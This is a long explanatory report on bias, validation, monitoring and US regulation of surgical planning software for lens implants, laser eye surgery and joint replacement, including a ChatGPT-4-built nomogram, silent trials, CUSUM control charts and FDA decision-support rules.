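Some kinds of patient are rare. Langenbucher, Szentmáry and colleagues (2026), in *Segmented Versus Global Optimization of Intraocular Lens Constants Across Axial Length*, used a training set of 6,451 eyes with six models of lens implant. Only 6.3% of the eyes were shorter than 22 mm and 4.5% were longer than 26 mm. Fitting a formula minimises the total error, and most of that error comes from the other 89% of eyes, so the best overall fit can still be consistently wrong for short eyes.

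Researchers also leave out difficult patients. Stopyra, Voytsekhivskyy and Grzybowski (2025), in *Prediction of Seven Artificial Intelligence-Based Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Formulas*, tested 214 moderately long eyes in Poland and Ukraine. They excluded eyes with surgical complications, corneal disease, more than 2.00 D of corneal astigmatism or poor vision after surgery. Between 81% and 86% of the eyes tested were within 0.50 D of the predicted refraction, compared with 73.7% in a European registry they cite. The exclusions probably explain part of that gap. The Peking knee study left out 23 cases of severe deformity.

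Removing poor results from training data does more harm to a group that already has worse results. If the clinic in the example kept only eyes within 0.50 D of target, it would discard 39% of the smaller group's eyes and 15% of the larger group's. The smaller group's share of the training data would fall from 10% to about 7%.

A model can also learn the habits of a single centre. Aravind Eye Hospital in Chennai, India, normally aims for a refraction near zero to simplify planning (Siddiqui, Warner and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing IOL refraction prediction accuracy and A-constant optimization for cataract surgery patients*). Software that imitated its lens choices would aim for zero even for a patient who wanted to read without glasses. Park's SMILE model has a similar weakness because it learned from only two surgeons.

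Finally, the same measurement can mean different things in different patients, as with the corneal readings described earlier from eyes that have had laser surgery for short sight. *The influence of corneal ablation patterns on prediction error after cataract surgery* covers 83 such eyes, most of them also very long. Even with two formulas designed for eyes like these, the average errors were −0.83 D and −1.00 D, and only about a third of the eyes had errors within 0.50 D.

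*Comparison of intraocular lens power calculation formulas in patients with a history* describes a less familiar problem in eyes that had once had an acute angle-closure attack, a sudden rise in pressure when fluid cannot drain. These eyes had less predictable results than other eyes and tended to end up more short-sighted. To solve either problem, the software needs the patient's history or a better measurement, not more training data from ordinary eyes. *Accuracy of Modern IOL Power* notes that newer instruments can measure the back of the cornea directly.

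### Very short and very long eyes

In *Comparison of IOL power calculation formulas in short eyes using ESCRS calculator*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) applied seven current formulas, including Hill-RBF, to 124 eyes no longer than 22 mm. The share of eyes with a prediction error within 0.50 D ranged from 58% to 66%, and no formula was clearly best on that measure. Average errors ranged from −0.27 D to +0.29 D, so the predictions of two formulas for the same eyes differed by more than half a dioptre on average.

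Removing each formula's average error lowered the mean absolute errors only slightly, from a range of 0.41–0.48 D to 0.40–0.44 D. Most of the inaccuracy is therefore scatter between individual patients, which recalibration cannot remove. Short eyes need strong lenses, so a small mistake in predicting where the lens will settle has a large effect on the result.

Learning from past cases may still help somewhat. In the 87 short eyes that Che and colleagues studied, Hill-RBF predicted refraction to within 0.50 D in 77%, compared with 64% to 67% for three older formulas.

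About nine in ten patients in both studies were women, so poor predictions for short eyes mostly affect women. Yet comparing all women with all men might hardly show this.

*Investigating the Prediction Accuracy of Recently Updated Intraocular Lens Power Formulas* (Omoto, Sugawara and colleagues, 2022) compared five formulas for long eyes in 70 Japanese patients. Predictions were within 0.50 D for 66% of eyes with Hill-RBF and 71% with Kane, which combines optics with machine learning. The other three formulas reached 53% to 63%, but the differences could be due to chance.

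The larger analysis by Zhou and colleagues found no clear difference between formulas for eyes of 26 to 30 mm in the studies that reported results by length. Beyond 30 mm, a formula developed for very short-sighted eyes had an average error 0.37 D lower than SRK/T's. Ten of the 12 studies in the full analysis came from China, so these results may not apply as well elsewhere.

### Differences between countries and ethnic groups

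Siddiqui's team applied seven formulas to 985 patients in Chennai and 1,003 in Michigan. All the patients had the same model of lens implant, and both hospitals used the same type of measuring machine. When the lens constants were calibrated in Michigan, patients in Chennai finished 0.12 to 0.19 D more short-sighted on average than the five optical formulas predicted. The average errors for the two machine-learning formulas were 0.01 and 0.03 D. Nallasamy, a co-author of the paper, developed the more accurate of these two.

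The shift doesn't prove that ethnicity changes how an eye responds to surgery, because the hospitals also had different surgeons and different staff testing the patients' eyes afterwards. Even with the new population, every formula was more accurate overall in Chennai than in Michigan, probably in part because eye length varied less there. The study provides little evidence about the hardest cases, because it included only 12 long eyes from Chennai and excluded any eye outside the limits of any one formula.

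Broad ethnic labels would be a poor basis for correcting lens power formulas. *Investigation of the myopic outcomes of the newer intraocular lens power calculation* reports that newer formulas left Korean patients with long eyes more short-sighted than predicted. In Omoto's Japanese patients, the newer formulas were off in the opposite direction, by 0.17 to 0.36 D on average. The choice of lens constants may explain some of this difference, but a surgeon who applied a single "East Asian" adjustment would have made the results worse in one of the two countries.

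Some studies find no difference between patient groups. *Comparison of Intraocular Lens Formulas in Patients With Postoperative Refractive Surprise* found no association between errors of more than 0.50 D and race or sex. These errors occurred in 8 of 35 African American patients (23%) and 59 of 297 white patients (20%). With only 35 African American patients, however, the true rate for that group could be from about 12% to 39%.

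### Differences between women and men

*Gender differences in refraction prediction error of five formulas for cataract surgery* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows how an average error near zero can conceal opposite errors in women and men. Across 8,431 eyes in Michigan, the SRK/T formula had an average error of −0.01 D, but on average women ended up 0.07 D more short-sighted than predicted and men 0.12 D more far-sighted. The newer Barrett Universal II formula had the same pattern, but the gap between women and men was about 0.10 D instead of 0.19 D.

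Much of the SRK/T gap between women and men came from differences in eye length and other measurements. After the team adjusted for those, sex accounted for about 0.06 D. Giving women and men separate lens constants reduced the average absolute error of SRK/T from 0.348 D to 0.340 D, a difference no patient would notice. The team had excluded the eyes with the largest errors, so the study cannot show whether the largest errors are more common in one sex.

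In *Does gender affect intraocular lens power calculations?*, Yasar, Yasar and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between the lens powers that four formulas recommended for women and for men in 210 Romanian eyes. That result does not show whether the recommendations were equally accurate. The surgeons aimed for zero refractive error in everyone, and men finished 0.14 D more far-sighted than women, the same direction as in Michigan. The paper cites Zhang's study for the opposite finding, an excess of far-sighted errors in women.

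### Hips and knees

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report the errors of joint-planning software separately by sex or ethnicity. The eight hip studies described earlier all came from China, so they cannot show whether the software predicts implant sizes equally well elsewhere.

Implant size may be less vulnerable to this problem than lens power, because the software can measure the patient's own bone on a CT scan instead of inferring its dimensions from other patients. Alignment is more vulnerable, because natural leg alignment varies between people and populations, and software that learns from surgeons' approved plans also learns which alignment those surgeons prefer. If they correct every leg to the same straight line, the software will recommend that line even for a patient whose legs are not naturally straight.

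### Were written rules any fairer?

Written rules had the same gaps and often rested on smaller samples. The Beijing SMILE rule came from 195 eyes treated by one surgeon. The traditional thigh-bone angle suited people of average height better than very short or very tall people. Zhou and colleagues note that older lens formulas left long eyes far-sighted often enough that surgeons learned to aim for some short sight. In Chennai, the older formulas also had larger average errors than the two that used machine learning.

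Data-driven systems can draw on many more patients. Hill-RBF began with data from 3,445 eyes and now has more than eight times as many. It also has an out-of-bounds warning, which printed formulas lack.

Bias in a written rule is easier to find and repair. Surgeons could add the Wang–Koch adjustment for long eyes to decades-old formulas. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a 2026 review, points out that nobody outside the company can examine the full design of the Kane formula. A hospital can only compare the formula's predictions with patients' results.

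### Wider data and local recalibration

Collecting more data helps most when the new patients resemble those the system serves badly. Data from another 10,000 ordinary eyes would help little with an eye 31 mm long. A maker could instead pool data on rare eyes from many hospitals, provided it recorded the lens, machine and surgeon for each result.

Local recalibration means measuring a formula's average error in a clinic's own patients and adjusting the formula to remove it. Siddiqui's team did this with 70% of the Chennai patients and tested the result on the rest. The share of eyes within 0.50 D rose from 73% to 83% with the older Hoffer Q formula and from 82% to 89% with SRK/T. The Nallasamy formula, which the team retrained on the local data, improved only from 89% to 91%. The first figure in each pair covers all the Chennai patients rather than just the test group, so the comparison is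 approximate.

A clinic can also recalibrate separately for short, ordinary and long eyes. Langenbucher's team required at least 40 eyes in each group, because an average based on fewer eyes is unstable. If a clinic's patients had the same mix of eye lengths as the team's training data, it would need about 630 operations to collect 40 short eyes and about 900 to collect 40 long ones, all with the same model of lens. Even with 40 eyes, if individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.53 D, as in Kim's short eyes, the clinic would know the group's average error only to within about 0.16 D.

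These separate adjustments improved accuracy only slightly. When the team applied length bands from the training data to other patients, the typical error fell by at most 0.027 D. The paper calls this the largest improvement, but its table includes one of 0.038 D when the team chose new bands for the patients it was testing. Both reductions are below the 0.05 D that the team considered clinically meaningful. But these figures are averages over all eyes, most of ordinary length, so the benefit for short and long eyes could be larger.

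With few patients, a clinic can apply only part of the shift it observes. If it has results from n eyes in the group, a common statistical rule for the share to apply is:

share = n ÷ (n + s²/t²)

Here s is the standard deviation of individual errors and t is the typical size of true differences between groups. With s at 0.53 D and t at 0.15 D, the clinic should apply about 44% of the shift it sees in 10 eyes, or 76% if it has 40 eyes. For a group with three patients, the clinic would do better to use a formula tested on similar patients elsewhere.

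### A nomogram built with ChatGPT-4

A clinic can build its own formula instead of adjusting someone else's. Jun and colleagues aimed to show that clinicians could do this without writing code. They used records of 1,268 eyes of 752 patients who had SMILE in Seoul in 2020 and 2021. They put three-quarters of the eyes in the training set and kept each patient's eyes in the same set.

The team gave ChatGPT-4 a spreadsheet and a short series of instructions. They asked for formulas to calculate the sphere, the cylinder and the width of the treatment zone from eight measurements, and then for a web page that applied the formulas to measurements typed into boxes. The calculator worked in three browsers. The paper includes the instructions so that other clinics can repeat the process with their own records.

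The team checked the formulas against two ordinary statistics programs. The version from one of them, SPSS, shows how simple the result is:

sphere to enter = −0.140 + 1.095 × sphere + 0.023 × cylinder + 0.019 × corneal astigmatism

For a −6.00 D eye with no astigmatism, this gives −6.71 D.

Jun and colleagues concluded that their ChatGPT-4 formula was more accurate than a simple rule from another study. In the 318 test eyes, the average absolute error for the sphere was 0.31 D with the formula and 0.43 D with the rule. But, as explained earlier, their test counted the surgeons' deliberate adjustment as error.

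Using no nomogram would have scored even better on that test. The error of an unadjusted prescription would equal the sphere left after surgery, which averaged 0.21 D (standard deviation 0.23 D). That gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.31 D, compared with 0.38 D for ChatGPT-4's formula. No operation in the study was planned with the calculator. The study therefore shows that clinicians can build a nomogram this way, but not that patients would see better with it.

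The results for astigmatism are also inconsistent. The text describes the simple rule as significantly less accurate, with an error standard deviation of 0.391 D, but the table gives it the lowest root-mean-square error of the four, 0.239 D. A root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the standard deviation of the same errors, so at least one figure is wrong.

The formula does adjust for one uncommon group, the roughly 9% of eyes with astigmatism in the less usual direction. For these eyes, the SPSS version reduces the cylinder correction by about 0.16 D. This adjustment is based on at most 89 eyes. The paper gives no separate results for the 30 such eyes in the test set, although the team recommends testing by subgroup in future.

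Highly myopic eyes were even rarer in the training set, where the average sphere was −3.64 D with a standard deviation of 1.28 D. If the values followed a bell curve, only about four of the 950 eyes would have been beyond −7.00 D. The formula will still produce a number for a −9.00 D eye, and the paper describes no warning for values outside the training range.

Clinics that copy the method should instruct ChatGPT-4 to leave the input boxes empty when the page opens. The team asked it to fill them with a randomly chosen patient's measurements, so anyone who overlooked a box would get a plausible setting based partly on another person's eye. Jun and colleagues do recommend that the surgeon review and confirm every setting.

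A clinic should also decide where its patient data will go. The paper describes loading the spreadsheet into ChatGPT-4, but elsewhere says the team did not use ChatGPT to compute the nomogram from individual patients' data. Newer models make such a calculator easier to build, but they cannot replace the missing data on patients the clinic has never treated.

### The US rule on discrimination by decision tools

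US hospitals also have a legal duty to look for some of these problems. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the term includes flowcharts as well as software, so a printed nomogram would also count. The rule would not cover a laser clinic that receives no federal money.

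The regulation prohibits hospitals from discriminating through their use of these tools. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools that use any of the protected characteristics as an input, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

Many surgical tools use such inputs. The Seoul SMILE table adjusts for age, and Park's model uses both age and sex. *The effect of corneal power on the accuracy of 14 IOL power* lists four lens formulas that use sex, including Hill-RBF 3.0 and Kane. The regulation does not ban these inputs, and removing them could make predictions less accurate.

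A hospital that checks only a tool's inputs could miss bias. SRK/T does not use sex as an input, so the duty to identify tools by their inputs does not cover it, though the general prohibition still does. In Michigan, its errors ran in opposite directions for women and men. A hospital can find such differences only by comparing predictions with results in each group.

Section 92.210 is still in force after a court ruling against other parts of the 2024 rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions to the extent that they treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. A government notice published in June (Federal Register, 2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

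Hospitals may soon get less information about some predictive tools. *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the existing "model card" requirement, under which developers of certified health-record software must disclose the training data, intended patients and known risks of the predictive tools they supply with it. In December 2025, the government proposed removing this requirement, and *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, by the law firm Fenwick, gave August 2026 as the expected date for a final rule. The requirement probably never covered most online lens calculators or the software inside a laser, because it applies only to tools supplied with certified health-record software.

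## How should a hospital move from the rule to the model and keep checking it?

A hospital should move from the rule to the model in stages. It first appoints someone to be responsible for the model, then runs the model on real cases without showing surgeons the output, and then shows them the output beside the old rule's. Next it uses the model for a limited set of ordinary cases, expanding only if the results hold up. The hospital has to keep checking afterwards, because a new laser, measuring device or software version can make an accurate model inaccurate. A small clinic can detect a shift in its average result within months, but it would need years to detect a rise in rare large errors.

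No published study seems to follow a model for surgical settings through all these stages. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group whose members include hospitals, companies and patient organisations, recommends a similar order for medical AI in general. Its guide starts with a silent evaluation, followed by a small pilot and then wider release, with audits to decide whether to keep, change or retire the system (CHAI, 2024).

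The table applies this order to a laser clinic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.35 D. The limits are illustrative.

| Step | What staff record | Who decides to continue | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | Software version, patients and equipment it covers, the old rule in writing | Head of surgery | Nobody with enough time and authority takes the job |
| Silent trial, about 100 eyes | Inputs, both recommendations, setting used, three-month result | Owner and a surgeon from outside the project | An estimated average miss above 0.07 D, or an unexplained gap of more than 1.00 D between rule and model |
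| Side by side, with the rule as default | Surgeon's own setting, both recommendations, final setting, reason for any large departure | Owner and the surgeons involved | Surgeons miss a gross error planted in a practice case |
| Limited release, 50 ordinary eyes | The same, plus three-month results | Safety committee | Two eyes more than 1.00 D off target |
| Wider release | The same, plotted on a running chart | Safety committee, at each review | The chart reaches its alarm limit, or staff trace a large error to the software |

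Any surgeon should be able to suspend the model immediately, but only the committee should be able to restart it. In a single-surgeon clinic, the surgeon will probably be the owner, so someone else should review the figures, such as the optometrist who measures the results.

### What a silent trial can find

In a silent trial, the software makes recommendations on real cases, but nobody acts on them. The best surgical example comes from the urology service at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, although its software did not choose a setting. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which are obstructed and will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded the model's predictions while the treating clinicians saw none of them.

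The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in the original data to 0.50 in the silent trial. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than an unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than tossing a coin. At the team's chosen cut-off, the model flagged all 523 kidneys in the trial as obstructed, although 387 were not.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61). Adding age and the side of the body to the model barely helped. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the original images to PNG in the new ones. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. A laser clinic could have a similar failure if a new measuring machine exported astigmatism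 in the other notation.

The second trial also shows that a silent trial can establish little about small groups. The model detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but with so few cases, its true detection rate for girls could be as low as 54%.

For a laser setting, the clinic can estimate what the model's recommendation would have achieved:

estimated result = actual result + (setting used − model's setting)

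Suppose the surgeon enters −6.60 D under the old rule, the model recommends −6.35 D, and the eye finishes at +0.10 D. The model's setting would have left the eye at about 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 D. This estimate assumes that each dioptre entered removes one dioptre, which is less reliable when the two settings are far apart.

The clinic should also count how many patients fall outside the model's range and keep the model unchanged during the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends both for software that chooses heart-rhythm drugs. For joint replacement, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends stress-testing the model before clinicians use its output, with inputs such as scans that are distorted by metal or show anatomy unlike the training data.

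Silent trials of software that warns of deteriorating patients lasted from two weeks to 10 months, averaging 4.4 months, according to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*. A laser clinic needs time to collect its cases, plus three months for healing. A knee team can compare the planned gaps on the screen immediately but has to wait to compare patients' recovery.

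Many published silent trials do not report checking the model's outputs against what was actually true of the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025, and far fewer reported this check than reported technical scores. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials. An international project called CANAIRI is now writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

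### From side by side to routine use

A silent trial cannot show how surgeons will respond to the model's recommendations. When surgeons start to see the model's recommendation beside the rule's, the rule should remain the default, so that departing from usual practice still takes a deliberate choice. The clinic can use practice cases with planted errors to test whether surgeons notice a wrong recommendation, without putting patients at risk.

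In the limited release, the model's answer becomes the default for eyes that are well within its range and have had no earlier surgery. The clinic then waits for the three-month results before going further. The rule for stopping the release, two errors above 1.00 D in 50 eyes, is crude. If the true rate of such errors is 5%, the rule stops the release 72% of the time. If the rate is 2%, it does so only 26% of the time, and if the rate is an acceptable 1%, it still does so 9% of the time. Passing this stage therefore makes a very high rate of large errors unlikely, but the rate could still be twice what is acceptable.

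### How many eyes a clinic needs

To detect a shift in the average result, the number of eyes needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With a standard deviation of 0.35 D and a shift of 0.10 D, n is 7.84 × 12.25, or about 96 eyes. The standard error for 96 eyes is about 0.036 D, so an average more than 0.07 D from zero counts as a signal.

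Detecting a rise in large errors from 1% to 2% takes about 980 eyes at the same false-alarm and missed-detection rates, even if the clinic already knows that its old rate was 1%. Among 980 eyes, it would expect about 10 large errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. A clinic that treats 200 eyes a year would collect 96 in about six months and 980 in about five years, by which time it would probably have replaced the software.

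These numbers apply only if the error in each eye is independent of the errors in the others. Reinke and colleagues showed with surgical video that ignoring groups in the data makes results look more certain than they are, and a patient's two eyes form such a group. If the errors in the two eyes have a correlation of 0.5, the clinic needs about 144 eyes (from 72 patients) instead of 96 eyes.

A pooled registry helps with rare errors because 20 clinics of this size would together collect 980 eyes in about three months. But it would reveal only problems that many clinics share, such as a faulty software update. If large errors doubled at just one of the 20 clinics, the pooled rate would rise from 1% to 1.05%, which nobody would notice. Each clinic should therefore investigate every large error, starting with the inputs and the setting actually entered.

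### A running control chart

A single test after 96 eyes would detect a large shift later than necessary, and repeating the test every week would produce many false alarms. A control chart avoids both problems by plotting results in order against a limit chosen in advance. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adds up small deviations so that a persistent shift becomes visible.

Suppose a clinic averages the errors of each 10 eyes, with the plus and minus signs kept. To look for overcorrection, it calculates:

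new total = old total + batch average − 0.05 D

If the result is below zero, the total resets to zero. The 0.05 D is half the shift the clinic wants to detect, and it stops ordinary variation from building up. The alarm limit here is 0.50 D. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects undercorrection.

| Batch of 10 eyes | Average error (D) | Running total (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
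| 2 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | +0.17 | 0.16 |
| 5 | +0.11 | 0.22 |
| 6 | +0.21 | 0.38 |
| 7 | +0.14 | 0.47 |
| 8 | +0.19 | 0.61 |

The alarm sounds at batch 8, even though each batch on its own is within two standard errors (0.22 D) of zero. The running total was last at zero in batch 2, so staff should look for something that changed around batch 3.

By a standard approximation, monitoring with these limits gives a false alarm about once in 200 batches. It detects a true shift of 0.10 D after about 10 batches, or 100 eyes, and a shift of 0.20 D after about four batches.

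Healing adds to the delay. If the clinic treats 10 eyes a week and measures them after three months, surgeons will have treated about 190 eyes between the start of the shift and the alarm. Charting one-month results as well would give an earlier but less reliable warning.

The clinic can chart the gap between the rule's setting and the model's every day, without waiting for patients to heal. A sudden change in the average gap means that the inputs or the software have changed. A steady gap does not rule out other problems, such as a fault in the laser, which affects neither calculation.

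### What causes drift

Drift is a loss of accuracy after patients, equipment or technique have changed. Arba Mosquera and colleagues cite a comparison of two laser platforms in which the one with the more recent nomogram gave better results. Each cause of drift shows up in a different place, so a clinic has to watch more than one thing:

- After a technician services the laser, the same entry may remove slightly more or less tissue. Only test cuts or patients' results will show this.
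- A new measuring device can change the inputs. Staff can measure the same patients on the old and new devices before switching.
- A software update can change the recommendation for an identical eye. The owner can keep a file of past cases, run them through each new version and look at every recommendation that has moved.
- A surgeon may change technique, or a new surgeon may join. A chart for the whole clinic could hide the effect, so each surgeon needs a separate one.

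When the alarm sounds, staff should look for the cause before adjusting future settings. If they subtract the average error (about 0.15 D in the worked example) and the cause is a faulty laser part, the adjustment will itself cause an error once someone replaces the part. While they look for the cause, they should use the old rule only if the fault does not affect it too.

### What override records reveal and conceal

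A hospital can count overrides months before it has patients' results. Suppose surgeons normally override 5% of recommendations, or about two in a month of 40 eyes. Six or more overrides in a month would happen by chance only about one month in 70. If most of the surgeons gave "input was wrong" as the reason, the owner would know to check the measuring device.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training the software on clinicians' overrides of its recommendations. Each record would contain the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's identity and response, the organisation's circumstances, the action taken and the later outcome. Their framework comes from the care of long-term illnesses such as heart failure, and they have not yet published test results.

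Overrides can be divided into five types, according to whether the clinician had extra information, had the same information as the software but disagreed, lacked time or staff, followed a local protocol, or lacked the skill or confidence to do what the software recommended. Each type calls for a different remedy. For example, an override based on the result in the patient's other eye suggests that the software needs another input, while an override made because the recommended implant was out of stock is not evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

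The proposal gives more weight to clinicians whom the system estimates to be more capable. That estimate depends partly on how well the model predicts each clinician's choices, so a surgeon who correctly rejects a faulty recommendation could look less capable and lose influence over the next version. Singh and colleagues recognise that the system could converge on mistakes the clinicians share. They would therefore test it against patients' outcomes in cases not used for training, and reject it if the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes.

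They also warn that unthinking acceptance looks like endorsement. In surgery, this could hide a model's error from the people retraining it. Suppose the correct setting for a certain kind of eye is −6.40 D, which surgeons working alone would enter, but the model recommends −6.20 D. If the surgeons move nine-tenths of the way towards the recommendation, they enter −6.22 D. The records then show a disagreement of only 0.02 D, although the recommendation is wrong by 0.20 D.

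A model retrained to imitate those entries would recommend −6.22 D. If surgeons kept following it just as closely, it would still be wrong by about 0.12 D after five rounds of retraining. Retraining it to imitate the settings surgeons chose before seeing any advice would have removed the error in one round.

The patients' results would reveal the problem, because these eyes would end up about 0.18 D short-sighted on average. A laser clinic should therefore retrain the model on outcomes and record which past settings surgeons chose after seeing a recommendation. Knee surgeons have no agreed target for alignment, so they may lack such an independent check if they retrain planning software on approved plans that began as the software's own defaults.

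Singh and colleagues describe another trap, in which the software stops recommending an option because clinicians kept rejecting it. Nobody can then accept or reject that option, so the records contain no evidence that it was right. The override rate also falls, which makes the system appear to be improving.

### Keeping the old rule

The hospital can drop the old rule or keep it as a check and fallback. Keeping it helps during the change-over because the daily gap chart depends on it and anyone can calculate the rule's answer by hand if the software fails. Surgeons also stay in practice if they write down the rule's answer before they see the model's.

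A rule that isn't updated becomes a poor fallback, though. A clinic that updated its model but left a rule like Chengdu's extra 10% unchanged would go back to overcorrecting patients whenever the software failed. The owner should refit the rule to recent results at each review and keep a dated copy beside the laser.

The clinic also needs to decide in advance when to use the fallback and when to postpone. Laser correction and most lens and joint replacements can wait a day, so postponing is safer if the surgeon no longer trusts the rule or has forgotten how to apply it. Once an operation has begun, the team needs a usable alternative in the room, because a knee surgeon whose planning software fails after the first cut cannot start learning the manual method then.

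A clinic can reasonably drop the rule once the model has been stable for several years and the clinic has another independent check. It should still keep the last software release it tested, because that release may be a better fallback than a rule written for an older laser.

### What US hospital guidance asks for

The main US guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by CHAI and the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits hospitals. Under this guidance, hospitals should name someone with technical expertise to lead their use of AI, specify who monitors each tool, and keep their board informed. Before buying a tool, they should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate or tune it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients.

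The document recommends more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions than for administrative tools, so surgical planning software would need the more frequent checks. It also says hospitals should arrange for vendors to warn them of updates that might require an unplanned check, and should report safety incidents confidentially to an independent body. Its section on monitoring sets no sample sizes or alarm limits, so each hospital has to choose its own.

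In May 2026, CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks covering eight areas, including the management of outside suppliers. Its slides for community health centres, *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), recommend monitoring alerts and clear criteria for retiring a tool. According to the slides, 72% of US health systems are using or piloting AI, but under 30% have a formal governance framework. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for ownership and retirement rules but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

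The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification shortly after the playbooks appeared, and Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced in July 2026 that it was the first health network to earn it. The programme is for hospitals and health systems, so a stand-alone laser clinic would probably not qualify. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certification does not validate individual AI products. A surgeon at a certified hospital still has to ask the owner for the software's local results.

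## What do regulators require of makers, hospitals and surgeons?

Regulators put most duties on software makers, fewer on hospitals and almost none directly on surgeons. In the United States, a program that recommends a surgical setting can be exempt from review if surgeons can check the basis of its recommendations. The European Union has no such exemption, and from August 2028 it will require makers to design for human oversight. In the United Kingdom, an advisory commission reported its proposals in September 2026.

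### When US law exempts the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that a maker intends for treating patients. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision-support software out of that category. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
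2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It gives health professionals recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets them review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The agency's current reading of the criteria is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. It is non-binding guidance. For surgical software, it probably leads to these results:

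| Software | Probable position in the US |
|---|---|
| Web calculator that uses typed measurements, explains its basis and compares several laser settings | Exempt |
| The same calculator, recommending one setting | A device, though the FDA might choose not to enforce the rules |
| The same calculator, reading a scan of the cornea | A device |
| Nomogram built into the laser | A device |
| Knee planner that builds a model from a CT scan | A device |

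Whether the FDA treats software as a device often depends on whether the software uses a measurement or analyses an image. A corneal power that the surgeon types into the calculator is a single measurement, which the FDA counts as medical information, but a calculator that works out the power from a scan is analysing an image. The FDA's examples of devices include software that builds three-dimensional models from scans for planning orthopaedic surgery. AIJOINT, the program that planned hip replacements from CT scans in Ningde, would probably fall into this group.

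The FDA defines medical information as the kind that clinicians would share when making a decision about a patient, provided that accepted sources support its relevance. A patient's prescription and age clearly qualify. Park and colleagues' SMILE model is a harder case because one of its inputs is the surgeon's identity, which is not information about the patient and does not resemble any of the FDA's examples.

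The criterion on recommendations is the hardest for a nomogram to meet. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a "specific" treatment output, and a nomogram's output, such as −6.35 D, is specific. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that estimates the risk of complications after a lung transplant, but none of the examples produces a number for a clinician to enter into a machine.

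The Beijing and Seoul rules differ by up to 1.5 D for the same eye, so a maker would find it hard to argue that only one setting is appropriate. Showing the predicted result at −6.20, −6.35 and −6.50 D would be safer legally and would give the surgeon more to check.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the last criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. Surgeons do not have to be able to redo the calculation, so both a one-line formula and a model made of hundreds of decision trees can qualify. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because the user has no time to review the basis for its recommendation. A laser plan made days ahead leaves time for that review, but a recommendation in the middle of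 a knee operation might not.

The FDA illustrates how much disclosure it expects with a hypothetical program that suggests what to do after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The program remains a device because its maker has not adequately disclosed the inputs, the variables that most influenced the recommendation, or whether the training and test data were independent. Park and colleagues' paper would also disclose too little about independence, since it describes no step to keep a patient's two eyes in the same group.

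Software that meets all four criteria is still a device if it meets the legal test for class III, the highest-risk class. The FDA puts lasers for correcting eyesight in that class, so the maker of a nomogram built into such a laser has a much weaker claim to the exemption than the maker of a separate calculator.

The FDA generally does not treat licensed practitioners, including surgeons, as manufacturers if they make software only for their own practice and do not promote it to others. A clinic that followed Jun and colleagues' instructions for building a nomogram with ChatGPT-4 could therefore probably use it on its own patients without FDA review. This would change if the clinic offered the nomogram to other clinics.

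### How the FDA's approach changed in 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, was stricter about single recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics argued it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back new products. Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Draws More Criticism, This Time From Congress* reports that one critic, Senator Bill Cassidy, complained that the agency had "disregarded" what Congress intended.

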